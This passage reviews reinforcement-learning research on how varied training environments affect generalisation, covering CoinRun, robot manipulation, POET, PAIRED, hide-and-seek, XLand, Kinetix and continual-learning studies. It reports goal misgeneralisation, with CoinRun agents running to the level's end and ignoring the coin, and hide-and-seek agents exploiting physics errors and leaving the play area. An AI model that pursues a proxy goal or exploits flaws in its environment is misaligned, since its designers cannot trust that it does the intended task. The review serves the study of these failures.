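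The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on a new level every time. All the agents had the same amount of practice, so those with fewer levels repeated each one more often. This table gives the success rates for two kinds of network:

| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Simpler network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 67% |
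| 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 73% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% | 78% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that has almost mastered its 100 training levels thus fails a third of the time on new ones. Training on more levels helps a great deal, but so does using a deeper network, which did about as well with 1,000 levels as the simpler one did with 8,000. With the number of levels fixed at 500, performance on new levels also improved when the researchers replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or penalised large weights in the network. These changes resemble the environmental noise and connection penalties that helped Kouvaris and colleagues' gene networks generalise.

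The number of training levels an agent needs also depends on the task. In random mazes, the agent saw only its immediate surroundings and had to remember where it had been. After training on 16,000 levels, it solved 87% of new mazes. It needed 128,000 levels to reach 99%.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen and found that closing the gap in performance between training levels and new ones could take as many as 10,000 training levels. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, returning them to the first level after every failure. This is roughly how researchers had been training agents on Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but presenting the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game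 in general.

Variety sometimes made it easier to learn the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, agents scored 14.0 in training when they had 100 levels to memorise, 10.4 with 1,600 levels, and 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels in a large collection teach agents skills they can use on the harder ones. Each agent played only one game, so the results of both studies are evidence of robustness within a game and don't show whether practice at one game helps with another.

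### Agents that ran past the coin

The CoinRun agents had a further weakness, which tests on ordinary levels could not reveal because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they generally ignored the coin, which earned the reward, and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a failure in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

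Training on a large number of levels did not prevent it. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59% of the time, often because the coin happened to be in the way. A baseline agent collected it 56% of the time, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

The coin is at the right in every training level, so the rules "go to the coin" and "go right" always earn the same reward. The agent can learn more about the obstacles from extra levels, because the obstacles vary, but it gets no evidence about which rule is correct and learns whichever is easier. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns agents that can cope with shifts in every relevant variable. Training on many levels doesn't meet that condition here, because the coin's position is relevant and never changes.

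A small amount of the right variety made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find them anywhere in the level. Mazes required more variety, as agents that had learned to find a piece of cheese near the top right corner kept relying on its location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

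Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time. The goal in training had always been both yellow and a line, so neither choice was clearly wrong. In another game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they could never use.

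In all these experiments the intended objective stayed the same and the surroundings varied, in line with the environment claim. The agents became robust to new layouts, but their behaviour followed the intended objective only where the variation had made it distinguishable from alternative objectives.

### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

To change a physical robot's environment, someone has to carry equipment into another room rather than pick a new random seed. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) had people use a hand-held gripper to demonstrate each task, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug, in up to 32 places. They trained a separate policy for each task to imitate the demonstrations, then tested the policies in eight new places with new objects of the same type.

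They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and found that the shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − score = *βN*^α

*N* is the number of training environments, objects or environment-object pairs, β is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent, which is negative. If α were −½, for example, four times as many rooms would halve the shortfall. Policies for four tasks, trained in 32 rooms with a different object in each, succeeded between 85% and 92.5% of the time. Extra demonstrations made little difference beyond about 50 per room. The score for placing a computer mouse on its mat was 0.93, and Lin and colleagues predicted that reaching 0.99 would require 1,191 rooms, or 37 times as many. Each curve was fitted to only six data points, so that prediction is uncertain.

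The policies were highly robust across rooms and objects, which is impressive for a narrow objective, but the rooms were not the only source of variety. The policies used a vision network, DINOv2, that had already learned from a large collection of images. The pouring policy scored 0.90 with this network and 0.03 with an identical one trained from scratch. So even with 32 rooms, the robot depended on much broader earlier training. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the policies could do other tasks, which they thought would require data from thousands of tasks.

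In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested household robots in homes they had not trained in. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed. The researchers varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of different training examples the same. Performance generally improved with more locations. With 104, the robot did about as well as one that had trained in the test homes.

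This only worked after earlier training on data from other robots and tasks. Models trained directly on the 104 locations, or directly on the test homes, did much worse. In a separate comparison, leaving out either the data from other kinds of robot in many homes or the laboratory data on a wide range of tasks significantly reduced performance. The robots' success in new homes is robustness, but the benefit they got from other tasks and robots is transfer, which supports the claim about objectives as much as the claim about environments.

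Recent studies disagree about the value of additional rooms. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained robots on 50,000 simulated demonstrations and found that varying the number of environments these came from had little effect. Adding demonstrations from a fixed set of environments did make the robots better at picking up objects. The number of environments may have mattered little because each had several rooms, so even a small set provided many different backgrounds. The researchers also suggest that variety in shapes and physical interactions mattered more than visual variety. *DexRepNet++* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a hand to grasp and found that more training objects helped, but the gains were small beyond 200.

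Varying the scenes and varying the objects also have different effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), researchers trained robots with one object in up to 16 scenes, or with up to eight objects in one scene each. Adding scenes raised success in unfamiliar scenes by 36.5 percentage points with one training method and 31 with another. But with unfamiliar objects, both methods did worse than the policy they had started from, a result known as negative transfer. One method recovered as the number of scenes grew, and the other did not. With eight training tasks of either kind, varying the scenes led to 6.6 points more success in new scenes than varying the objects did, while varying the objects led to 9.4 points more success with new objects.

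This is a milder form of the CoinRun result. Training on varied objects eventually helped with new scenes as well as new objects, but most of the benefit was on the dimension that had varied in training. A review of earlier robot studies in *HubEgo-100K* (2026) fits this pattern. Backgrounds stop being an obstacle when the training data cover them well, while camera position remains the hardest factor.

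Robots can also become more robust without seeing more places. In *Many Ways to Succeed* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), robots attempted the same task repeatedly under the same conditions and earned a bonus only for successful attempts that differed from the others. On a real two-armed robot, average success under unfamiliar conditions was 75%, compared with 64% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues suggest that a robot with several ways of doing a task has alternatives when conditions change. As in Weltevrede and colleagues' cross-shaped grid, the benefit came from more varied experience of the same contexts. This too is robustness, because the robots still performed the tasks they had practised.

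## Curricula that generate new worlds and tasks

Drawing training conditions at random wastes much of a learner's practice, because an agent learns nothing from a maze it always solves or one with no way out. In a curriculum, what the agent trains on next depends on what it can already do. The automatic domain randomization that trained OpenAI's robot hand is a simple example. More ambitious curricula generate whole terrains, mazes and games. They can supply new surroundings indefinitely, so if variety alone makes agents general, agents trained this way should become general.

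### Terrains that evolve with their walkers

At Uber AI Labs, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved obstacle courses alongside the two-legged walkers that had to cross them. The walkers move through a two-dimensional simulation. They earn reward for going forward, lose a little for tilting or wasting effort, and lose 100 points for falling over. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

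1. It picks courses whose walkers already score at least 200 and randomly alters their gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness. It keeps an altered course only if the walker that starts there scores between 50 and 300, which rules out hopeless and trivial courses. Courses unlike the existing ones get priority.
2. Each walker trains on its own course.
3. POET tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes the resident's place.

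Up to 20 courses are active at a time. Once that limit is reached, new courses replace the oldest. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had invented and solved. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, which avoids the penalty for falling. The researchers also tried a conventional curriculum that led a walker in small steps from flat ground towards one of POET's courses, using as much training as POET had. It often worked for the easiest of three classes of course but fell well short on the harder ones.

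POET's success depended heavily on moving walkers between courses. In one run, a walker learned to shuffle along flat ground without standing up. When POET put it on a course with small stumps, it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. With the same amount of training, the shuffling walker scored only 309 there. Without these transfers, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

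This is good evidence that varied surroundings can free a learner from bad habits even when the objective stays the same, but not that they produce a general walker. Each walker trains for one course at a time, and the experiments measured how difficult and varied the solved courses were, not how many a single walker could cross. The original POET also had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation, according to *Enhanced POET* (2020), which presents a successor.

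### Choosing mazes by regret

POET's designers set the score limits it uses to measure difficulty. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used a second learner instead in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They call the general problem unsupervised environment design. Researchers specify what can vary in an environment, such as wall positions, and an algorithm chooses which versions the agent trains on.

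In their method, PAIRED, one network builds mazes and two agents try to solve them. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist provides a standard of comparison. The builder's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The antagonist receives the same reward as the builder, while the protagonist receives the negative of it. Suppose an agent earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, with less for taking longer, and nothing for failing. The builder might have a choice of three mazes:

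| Maze | Antagonist's average return | Protagonist's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Corridor with two turns | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PAIRED's builder gets its highest reward for building the corridor. A "minimax" builder, rewarded only for keeping the protagonist's return low, would wall off the goal, and the protagonist would learn nothing. If the builder chose at random, two thirds of the training would be on mazes that are too easy or impossible.

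Regret also discourages needlessly hard mazes. In a long labyrinth, the antagonist might take so long that it earned only 0.4. Even if the protagonist always failed, its regret would be 0.4, which is less than in the corridor. The builder therefore does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. When the protagonist masters the corridor, its regret there falls, and the builder has to make a harder maze.

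Dennis and colleagues tested their agents in mazes that people had designed. Agents trained with PAIRED solved one difficult maze in 40% of trials and another in 18%. Agents trained by a minimax builder solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes never solved either. Randomly placed blocks seldom form long walls, so those agents had little practice following them. In a separate test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged hopper. A minimax adversary at full strength kept the hopper's reward at zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task achievable.

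The objective in the mazes was always to reach the goal, so the choice of surroundings accounts for the improvement. The result still shows robustness at only one kind of task, and a success rate of 18% is low. Dennis and colleagues also proved that if neither the protagonist nor the team of builder and antagonist can do better by changing strategy, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They acknowledge that training may never reach that point.

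### Opponents as a curriculum

An opponent that learns can keep a game difficult without anyone designing new levels. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' reward is the reverse. Agents can move the boxes and ramps in the play area or lock them in place. At the start of each game, the seekers can't move, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

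The agents learned by playing against one another, and their strategies changed in six phases:

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase hiders, who run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
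| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, the agents received no reward for touching boxes. After the hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. This resembles the feedback that the social brain hypothesis proposes for primates, and it happened while each team's objective stayed the same. Fewer phases of strategy appeared when the researchers reduced the random variation in the rooms and objects.

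To test whether the agents had learned anything more widely useful, the researchers gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of object and compared them with untrained agents and with agents that had practised seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had passed out of sight. They learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than untrained agents, even though shelters had been central to their game.

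Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents reused some of what they had learned about perceiving the scene, but that their skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek to be useful elsewhere. A fixed objective and improving opponents had produced inventive play but only modest transfer. They also doubted that this version of the game would produce a seventh phase.

### Worlds, goals and players together

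DeepMind's XLand varied the players' goals as well as their surroundings and opponents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines each XLand task as a combination of a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. The world consists of terrain, movable objects and the players' gadgets. Goals combine simple relations, so a player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or keep an opponent in view. Each agent receives a description of its own goal but not of the other players' goals.

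The training system generated tasks and kept only those on which the agent reliably did better than random actions but seldom scored high, and on which random actions didn't already do well. Removing this filter cut performance by about 65%, more than removing other parts of the system did. The researchers also adjusted the filter's thresholds during training by training several agents at once and copying the settings of those that improved most.

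The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues tested it on 11,746 held-out tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairings of worlds and games with seven other players. It earned some reward in 95% of them, and the rest were impossible even for people. This is a low standard, because an agent meets it by satisfying its goal for one of the 900 steps in an episode. A more demanding measure compares the agent's score with that of the best available mixture of DeepMind's own trained agents for each goal, rather than with human scores. The final agent reached at least 82% of this reference score on about nine in ten of the test games.

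The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek. In one, the agent had to reach an upper floor in a world without ramps, a kind of world that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with its gadget and walked up. It failed at tasks that required several ramps, and at one where it had to lead a player that was following it onto a particular floor, though it learned that one with half an hour of extra training. On a selection of the handmade tasks, the same amount of extra training raised the agent's score from 39% of the maximum to 77%, while agents trained from scratch for half an hour reached only 9%. These results show clear transfer, and XLand's tests covered a far wider range of goals than those for hide-and-seek or PAIRED.

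The worlds, the goals and the other players all varied together, so the agent's generality can't be credited to the environment alone. The task-filter experiment, for example, left all three varying. Separating them in XLand would also be difficult, because another player's goal is part of an agent's surroundings. The agents never trained on hide-and-seek, but they got better at both roles during training. Stooke and colleagues point out that the agents had often had the goal of seeing another player while that player was busy with something else. Giving the players more goals therefore also made each agent's environment more varied.

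DeepMind's next system also varied the rules of the world. The Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added "production rules" to XLand. Under one rule, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and other objects take their place. The system can hide all or part of a rule, which forces the agent to experiment. With these rules, XLand has more than 10^40 possible tasks.

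The new agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task, each lasting between 10 and 40 seconds. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory and can use what it discovered earlier. This is meta-learning, and it rewards memory just as the ten tries in a room without a sign did. When the team tested AdA on new tasks, they left its network's weights unchanged, so it had to learn from its experience within the episode. It adapted to difficult handmade tasks about as quickly as trained human players.

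Variety alone did not produce this ability. An ordinary recurrent network could not adapt in the new XLand, whereas networks that could look back over stored experience did much better. Two methods of selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability also made a large difference. The Adaptive Agents Team found that adaptation also depended on the size and complexity of the set of training tasks. This finding does not separate the effect of varied environments from that of broad objectives, because each task has its own combination of world, rules, goals and players, and adding tasks therefore increases both kinds of variety.

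### One objective for many machines

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether a single objective is enough. Its agents trained on tens of millions of randomly generated levels in a two-dimensional physics simulator. In every level, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Success earns 1 point and touching red loses 1, with a small extra reward for bringing green closer to blue.

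Almost everything else varies. A level can contain circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters in any arrangement, and the agent controls all the motors and thrusters. These parts can make a walking robot, a lunar lander, a catapult or a game of pinball. The agent receives a complete description of the scene, including each object's position, speed and friction, so it doesn't need memory to work out which context it is in.

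Most random levels are either trivial or impossible. To choose useful ones, Matthews and colleagues estimated the agent's probability *p* of solving each level and calculated its learnability:

learnability = *p*(1 − *p*)

A level that the agent solves half the time has a learnability score of 0.25, one that it solves 95% of the time scores about 0.05, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. The system periodically tested the agent on many random levels and selected those with high learnability to train on next. In preliminary runs, two other selection methods did no better than random choice. One was prioritised level replay, which estimates regret. An adapted version of it had greatly improved AdA, so a curriculum that works well in one family of worlds may be useless in another.

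Matthews and colleagues tested the agents on 74 hand-designed levels of three sizes. Without practicing on them, the agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. Progress on the large levels was slow and uneven, perhaps because a larger share of the random levels at that size were impossible, which left the agents less to learn from.

The researchers also put a single machine in the middle of an otherwise empty level, with a blue target out of reach above it, so the best the agent could do was move the machine directly below the target. It did this very well with a car and a machine driven by thrusters, and slightly less well with a snake. It also tended to move 2,000 randomly assembled machines towards the target, but less reliably. It could not have memorised a routine for each one, so it had evidently learned something general about moving machines.

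The benefits were greater after some practice. Matthews and colleagues trained copies of the general agent further on individual large levels and compared them with new agents trained only on those levels. The pretrained agents generally learned faster. They became competent at hard versions of two standard walking and hopping tasks. The general agent could do neither at first, and the new agents could not solve them consistently. On one level with a thruster and large obstacles, pretraining slowed learning.

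In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its target to build up enough speed to jump a gap. The extra reward for getting closer discourages this, and agents trained from scratch never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent succeeded about 5% of the time when it first encountered the level. It learned from those few successes and, after a little more training, could do the task reliably. The researchers stress that this was unusual and happened on only two of the 74 levels.

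These results support the environment claim better than CoinRun or the robot hand did. The reward rule never changed, yet agents controlled machines they had never encountered and learned new levels faster. However, the generator could in principle have produced all the handmade levels, and the laws of motion stayed the same. An agent that can drive an unfamiliar car in Kinetix has shown competence at two-dimensional mechanics, which is much narrower than general capability. Matthews and colleagues also suggest using Kinetix to study lifelong learning, in which an agent has to keep learning as its tasks change.

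It is also debatable whether Kinetix has only one objective. "Make green touch blue" resembles the instruction to fetch whichever colour is on the sign. The reward formula is constant, but the scene determines whether the agent has to walk, land or throw something, and Matthews and colleagues describe the levels as diverse tasks, not variations on one task. Kinetix shows that one reward rule can train a fairly flexible agent if the scenes require different behaviour, but it doesn't show whether adding scenes is better than adding goals. An experimenter could test this by comparing the agent with one trained on fewer machines and more kinds of reward, but the researchers left other rewards to future work.

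### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, suggests in *AI-GAs* (2019) that systems of this kind could lead to human-level AI. He contrasts them with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and eventually combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead start simple and learn as much of the design as possible. Its three parts would search for better network architectures, learning algorithms and environments to learn in.

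Clune has two main reasons for preferring this approach. One is that learned solutions have tended to replace handmade ones in machine learning. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to detect edges and textures, but from about 2012 they found that networks could learn better detectors from data. Clune expects the same to happen to the design of learning systems, including their training environments. His other reason is that evolution has already produced the human mind from primitive replicators through a simple process of variation and selection.

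The evolutionary argument shows that the approach can work, given enough time and the right conditions, but it reveals little about what those conditions are. Clune accepts that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation. He considers the generation of environments the least understood of the three parts and probably the hardest. Human evolution also involved many different demands, so it doesn't show that an algorithm could do without varied goals.

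Wang, Clune and their colleagues, who developed POET, argue that no amount of competition at a fixed task, such as Go, would produce an AI that can write poetry and invent mathematics. They conclude that the environment has to change, and that this must ultimately include the reward function. So some of the strongest advocates of generated worlds expect general intelligence to need generated goals as well.

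### Learned worlds

XLand and Kinetix can only contain what their programmers made possible. A learned world model might not have that limit. It is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and its action. Once trained, the model can replace a simulator, and an agent can practise entirely on its predictions. Researchers have explored this since at least 2018. Matthews and colleagues suggest that with large world models, computing power could become the only limit on how much experience an agent gets.

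By 2026, learned models and generators written as code were the two main ways to create new environments. Zhang and colleagues compare the two. Code lets researchers control what varies and reliably check whether an agent has succeeded, and code generators now also produce software tools for language-model agents to practise with. Learned models can cover a wider and more open-ended range of worlds, but researchers need additional methods to control them and ensure the worlds are valid.

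Validity matters because agents are good at finding mistakes. The hide-and-seek agents exploited small inaccuracies in the physics, and some hiders left the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. A programmer can find the faulty rule in a simulator and correct it. In a learned model, the rules are spread across a network's weights, so an agent could come to rely on errors nobody has noticed. Its skills might then be useless outside the model.

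A learned world model that predicts only images does not give the agent a goal, so someone has to add a reward that makes sense in that world. Zhang and colleagues note that new rules automatically create new families of tasks. For example, researchers can reward sailing in a world with boats but not in a world without water. It is therefore hard to keep the objective fixed across very different worlds, unless it is something as abstract as touching a blue shape.

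Existing games are another source of variety. *NitroGen* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a game-playing model trained on 40,000 hours of internet video covering more than 1,000 games. The videos provide a very wide range of environments without a world generator, but commercial games differ in their aims as well as their rules, so this approach also varies environments and objectives together.

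## Environments that keep changing during training

Most of the game-playing and simulated agents described so far trained on a mixture of worlds, with a different one drawn for each episode. A curriculum changes the mixture only in response to the agent's progress. In a shifting world, conditions change over time regardless of what the agent has learned, and earlier conditions may never return.

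An agent can learn different things from the same environments depending on the order in which it sees them. If rooms where the red ball is correct are randomly mixed with rooms where the blue one is correct, the ball-fetching agent has to read the sign. If red is correct for a month and then blue is correct for a month, the agent can ignore the sign, learning to fetch red and later replacing that habit with fetching blue. It visits the same rooms equally often in both cases, but only the random order gives it a strong reason to learn one rule that covers them all.

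### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Forgetting is a fall in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones, as when the second agent can no longer fetch red. A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that its ability to learn anything new declines. This could happen even if it still performed all its old tasks perfectly.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, and later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did at best slightly better than a much simpler linear model, and some did worse.

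The same researchers also directly tested a narrow objective in a changing environment. They rewarded a simulated ant-like robot for moving forwards efficiently and changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse, so the changing environment had not made it adaptable. Performance also collapsed when friction stayed constant, so the changes were not the root of the problem. With constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps, but by 20 million the robot was failing in every episode.

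Most units in the robot's network had become dormant, or hardly ever active. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives the least-used units new random weights. In one of their image networks, it reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it largely preserved the robot's ability to adapt to changes in friction.

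Larger networks keep their plasticity for longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in a repeating cycle. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. In all but the smallest models, practice in other languages helped at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The point at which this started followed a power law:

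*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · *P*^0.83

*P* is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and *T* is the number of training blocks, each of 5 billion tokens in a single language. Doubling a model's size therefore lets it train about 77% longer before it declines. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, although the largest model in the study had only 314 million parameters. Mixing the languages did not prevent the decline in the three models tested this way, but the largest of them became slower than at its first test after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion.

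A wide mixture of tasks may protect plasticity better. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, trained a simulated robot arm on several tasks at once. Their largest networks had many dormant units when trained on 10 tasks and almost none when trained on 50. This is only indirect evidence, because the researchers did not test how well the networks learned new tasks afterwards, and dormant units were an unreliable guide to plasticity in the language models.

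### One shift in Banyan

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether varied training helps agents keep learning. It introduces Banyan, a small grid world in which an agent has to obtain a particular object. For example, placing a red circle next to a blue square might produce a green star, which might be an ingredient of something else. The agent sees which object it needs but not the recipe. The easiest tasks only require picking up the object, while the hardest have recipes six levels deep. Some wrong combinations end the episode with a penalty.

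Banyan lets researchers vary three things independently:

- the map layout, or where the walls are
- the objects that a recipe uses
- the structure of the recipe, or which sub-goals depend on which others

The table of what combines with what never changes. The layout affects where the agent can go, while the objects and the structure determine what earns reward. Varying the layout is therefore a form of environment variation, while varying the objects and the structure broadens the agent's objectives.

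An agent trains on one collection of tasks, or distribution, for 100 million steps and then moves to another without any reset. Seth and colleagues measure forward transfer, the effect of earlier training on later tasks, by the transfer gap:

Δ*ᵢ* = S_start(*dᵢ*) − S_end(*dᵢ*₋₁)

Here S_end(*dᵢ*₋₁) is the agent's success rate at the end of training on one distribution, and S_start(*dᵢ*) is its success rate when it begins the next. If it finishes at 0.8 and starts again at 0.5, the gap is −0.3. Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks:

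B(*k*, 1) = S_end(*d*₁; *k*) − S_end(*d*₁; 1)

This is the success rate on the first distribution after training on *k* distributions, minus the rate after training on the first alone. A negative value means the agent has forgotten some of what it knew, and a positive value means later training improved its performance on the first distribution.

In the first experiments, the distribution changed once. The researchers increased the number of layouts or object assignments in the first distribution from 1 to 10,000, or the number of structures from 1 to 256. More variety of any kind brought the transfer gap closer to zero, even when the new tasks required a different sequence of steps. Only variety in structure also improved performance on the earlier tasks. To improve on those, the agent had to practise different ways of organising its sub-goals. Broader objectives were not enough, since varying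 the objects also changes the objective.

A small transfer gap, like a small generalisation gap, may only mean that the agent always fails. Large random samples from one generator also resemble each other more than small samples do, so a shift between two varied distributions may be smaller than a shift between two narrow ones.

### Nine shifts

Seth and colleagues then trained agents on ten distributions in a row, using PPO. They varied layouts and structures together, with equal numbers of each. Beyond 16 of each, more variety led to lower success at the end of the sequence:

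| Layouts and structures in each distribution | Combinations at the hardest level | Success on the tenth distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of each | 256 | 0.94 |
| 32 of each | 1,024 | 0.89 |
| 64 of each | 4,096 | 0.87 |
| 128 of each | 16,384 | 0.83 |
| 256 of each | 65,536 | 0.81 |

With 16 of each, agents improved throughout, from about 0.69 on the first distribution to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, they improved only from about 0.79 on the third distribution to 0.81 on the tenth. Yet their success on the first distribution rose from 0.77 to 0.93 even though they never trained on it again, so they ended up better at those tasks than at the ones they had just practised.

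Performance on the old tasks improved, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the plateau. It also doesn't look like the loss of plasticity in the ant robot, and continual backpropagation did not fix it. Replay, which in this study meant extra practice on an earlier distribution after each new one, did not help. Giving each distribution its own output layer didn't help either. With separate output layers, success fell to about 0.1 at every shift before recovering, and the old tasks no longer benefited from later training. The plateau also remained when the researchers replaced the recurrent network with a transformer and when they tried 16 network sizes.

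The pattern also appeared in Kinetix, whose levels all share one goal. Agents kept improving from one distribution to the next when each had intermediate variety, but plateaued when each contained 65,536 levels. They forgot much of the first distribution when each contained 1 or 256 levels, but improved on it when each contained 65,536. In Banyan, the layouts and structures varied together over the nine shifts, so it is unclear which caused the plateau. The Kinetix result suggests that varied scenes can cause a plateau even if the stated goal stays the same.

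### Why progress stalls

Seth and colleagues think that when tasks are very varied, the agent learns more from each update about the distributions as a whole and less about what is particular to the current one, so learning continues while specialization stalls. They suggest, though they have not tested it, that the first distribution benefits so much because of a form of primacy bias, in which the features a network learns first shape everything it learns later.

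A simpler possibility is that the agents had too little practice. They trained for 100 million steps on each distribution, however many tasks it contained. Episodes last up to 256 steps, and one in six is at the hardest level. If every episode ran to its limit, an agent would attempt each of the 65,536 hardest combinations about once, compared with about 250 times each when there are only 256, so it would have little opportunity to learn the details of any one task. But the agent had no more practice on the first distribution than on the tenth, so this cannot explain why it ended up better at the first. Longer training on the most varied distributions could show whether the plateau is a real limit or just slow progress.

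The researchers changed one part of the system at a time, so a combination of remedies might succeed where each failed alone. They also note that their test worlds are far from real settings and that much larger networks might behave differently.

### Robots that learn one task after another

There is some evidence that large pretrained models behave differently, at least in how they forget. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train robot models on one simulated task after another, with no special protection for old skills. The models had already learned from images, text and robot demonstrations.

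On one set of tasks, the final model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 86% for a model trained on all the tasks together. The final model had forgotten almost nothing, and its success on held-out tasks rose by about 6 percentage points. Forgetting stayed below 2 points when the camera position, the lighting or the robot's location differed from task to task, and it also remained low over a sequence of 30 tasks.

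This stability depended on three features of the training. Final success fell to 30% when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of demonstrations, to 13% when they used a small network, and to 7% when they let training change all the model's weights instead of restricting it to a compact set of adjustments. Hu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is gentler because it mostly strengthens actions the model already tends to take, whereas demonstrations can push it towards actions it would almost never take.

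*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) confirms that imitation is riskier. Without replay of old data, two large pretrained models lost about 70 to 75 percentage points on earlier tasks in one test. Replaying 20% of each old task's data nearly eliminated the loss. With 2%, pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 points, while small models without pretraining lost 40 to 50. A little retraining quickly restored some of the pretrained models' lost skills, so those skills were still partly present.

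Broad pretraining can therefore make it much safer to learn tasks in sequence. But these robots learned at most a few dozen tasks, one at a time, while the plateau in Banyan appeared when each stage contained thousands. The robot studies don't show whether a large pretrained model would avoid that plateau.

### Frozen agents and agents that keep learning

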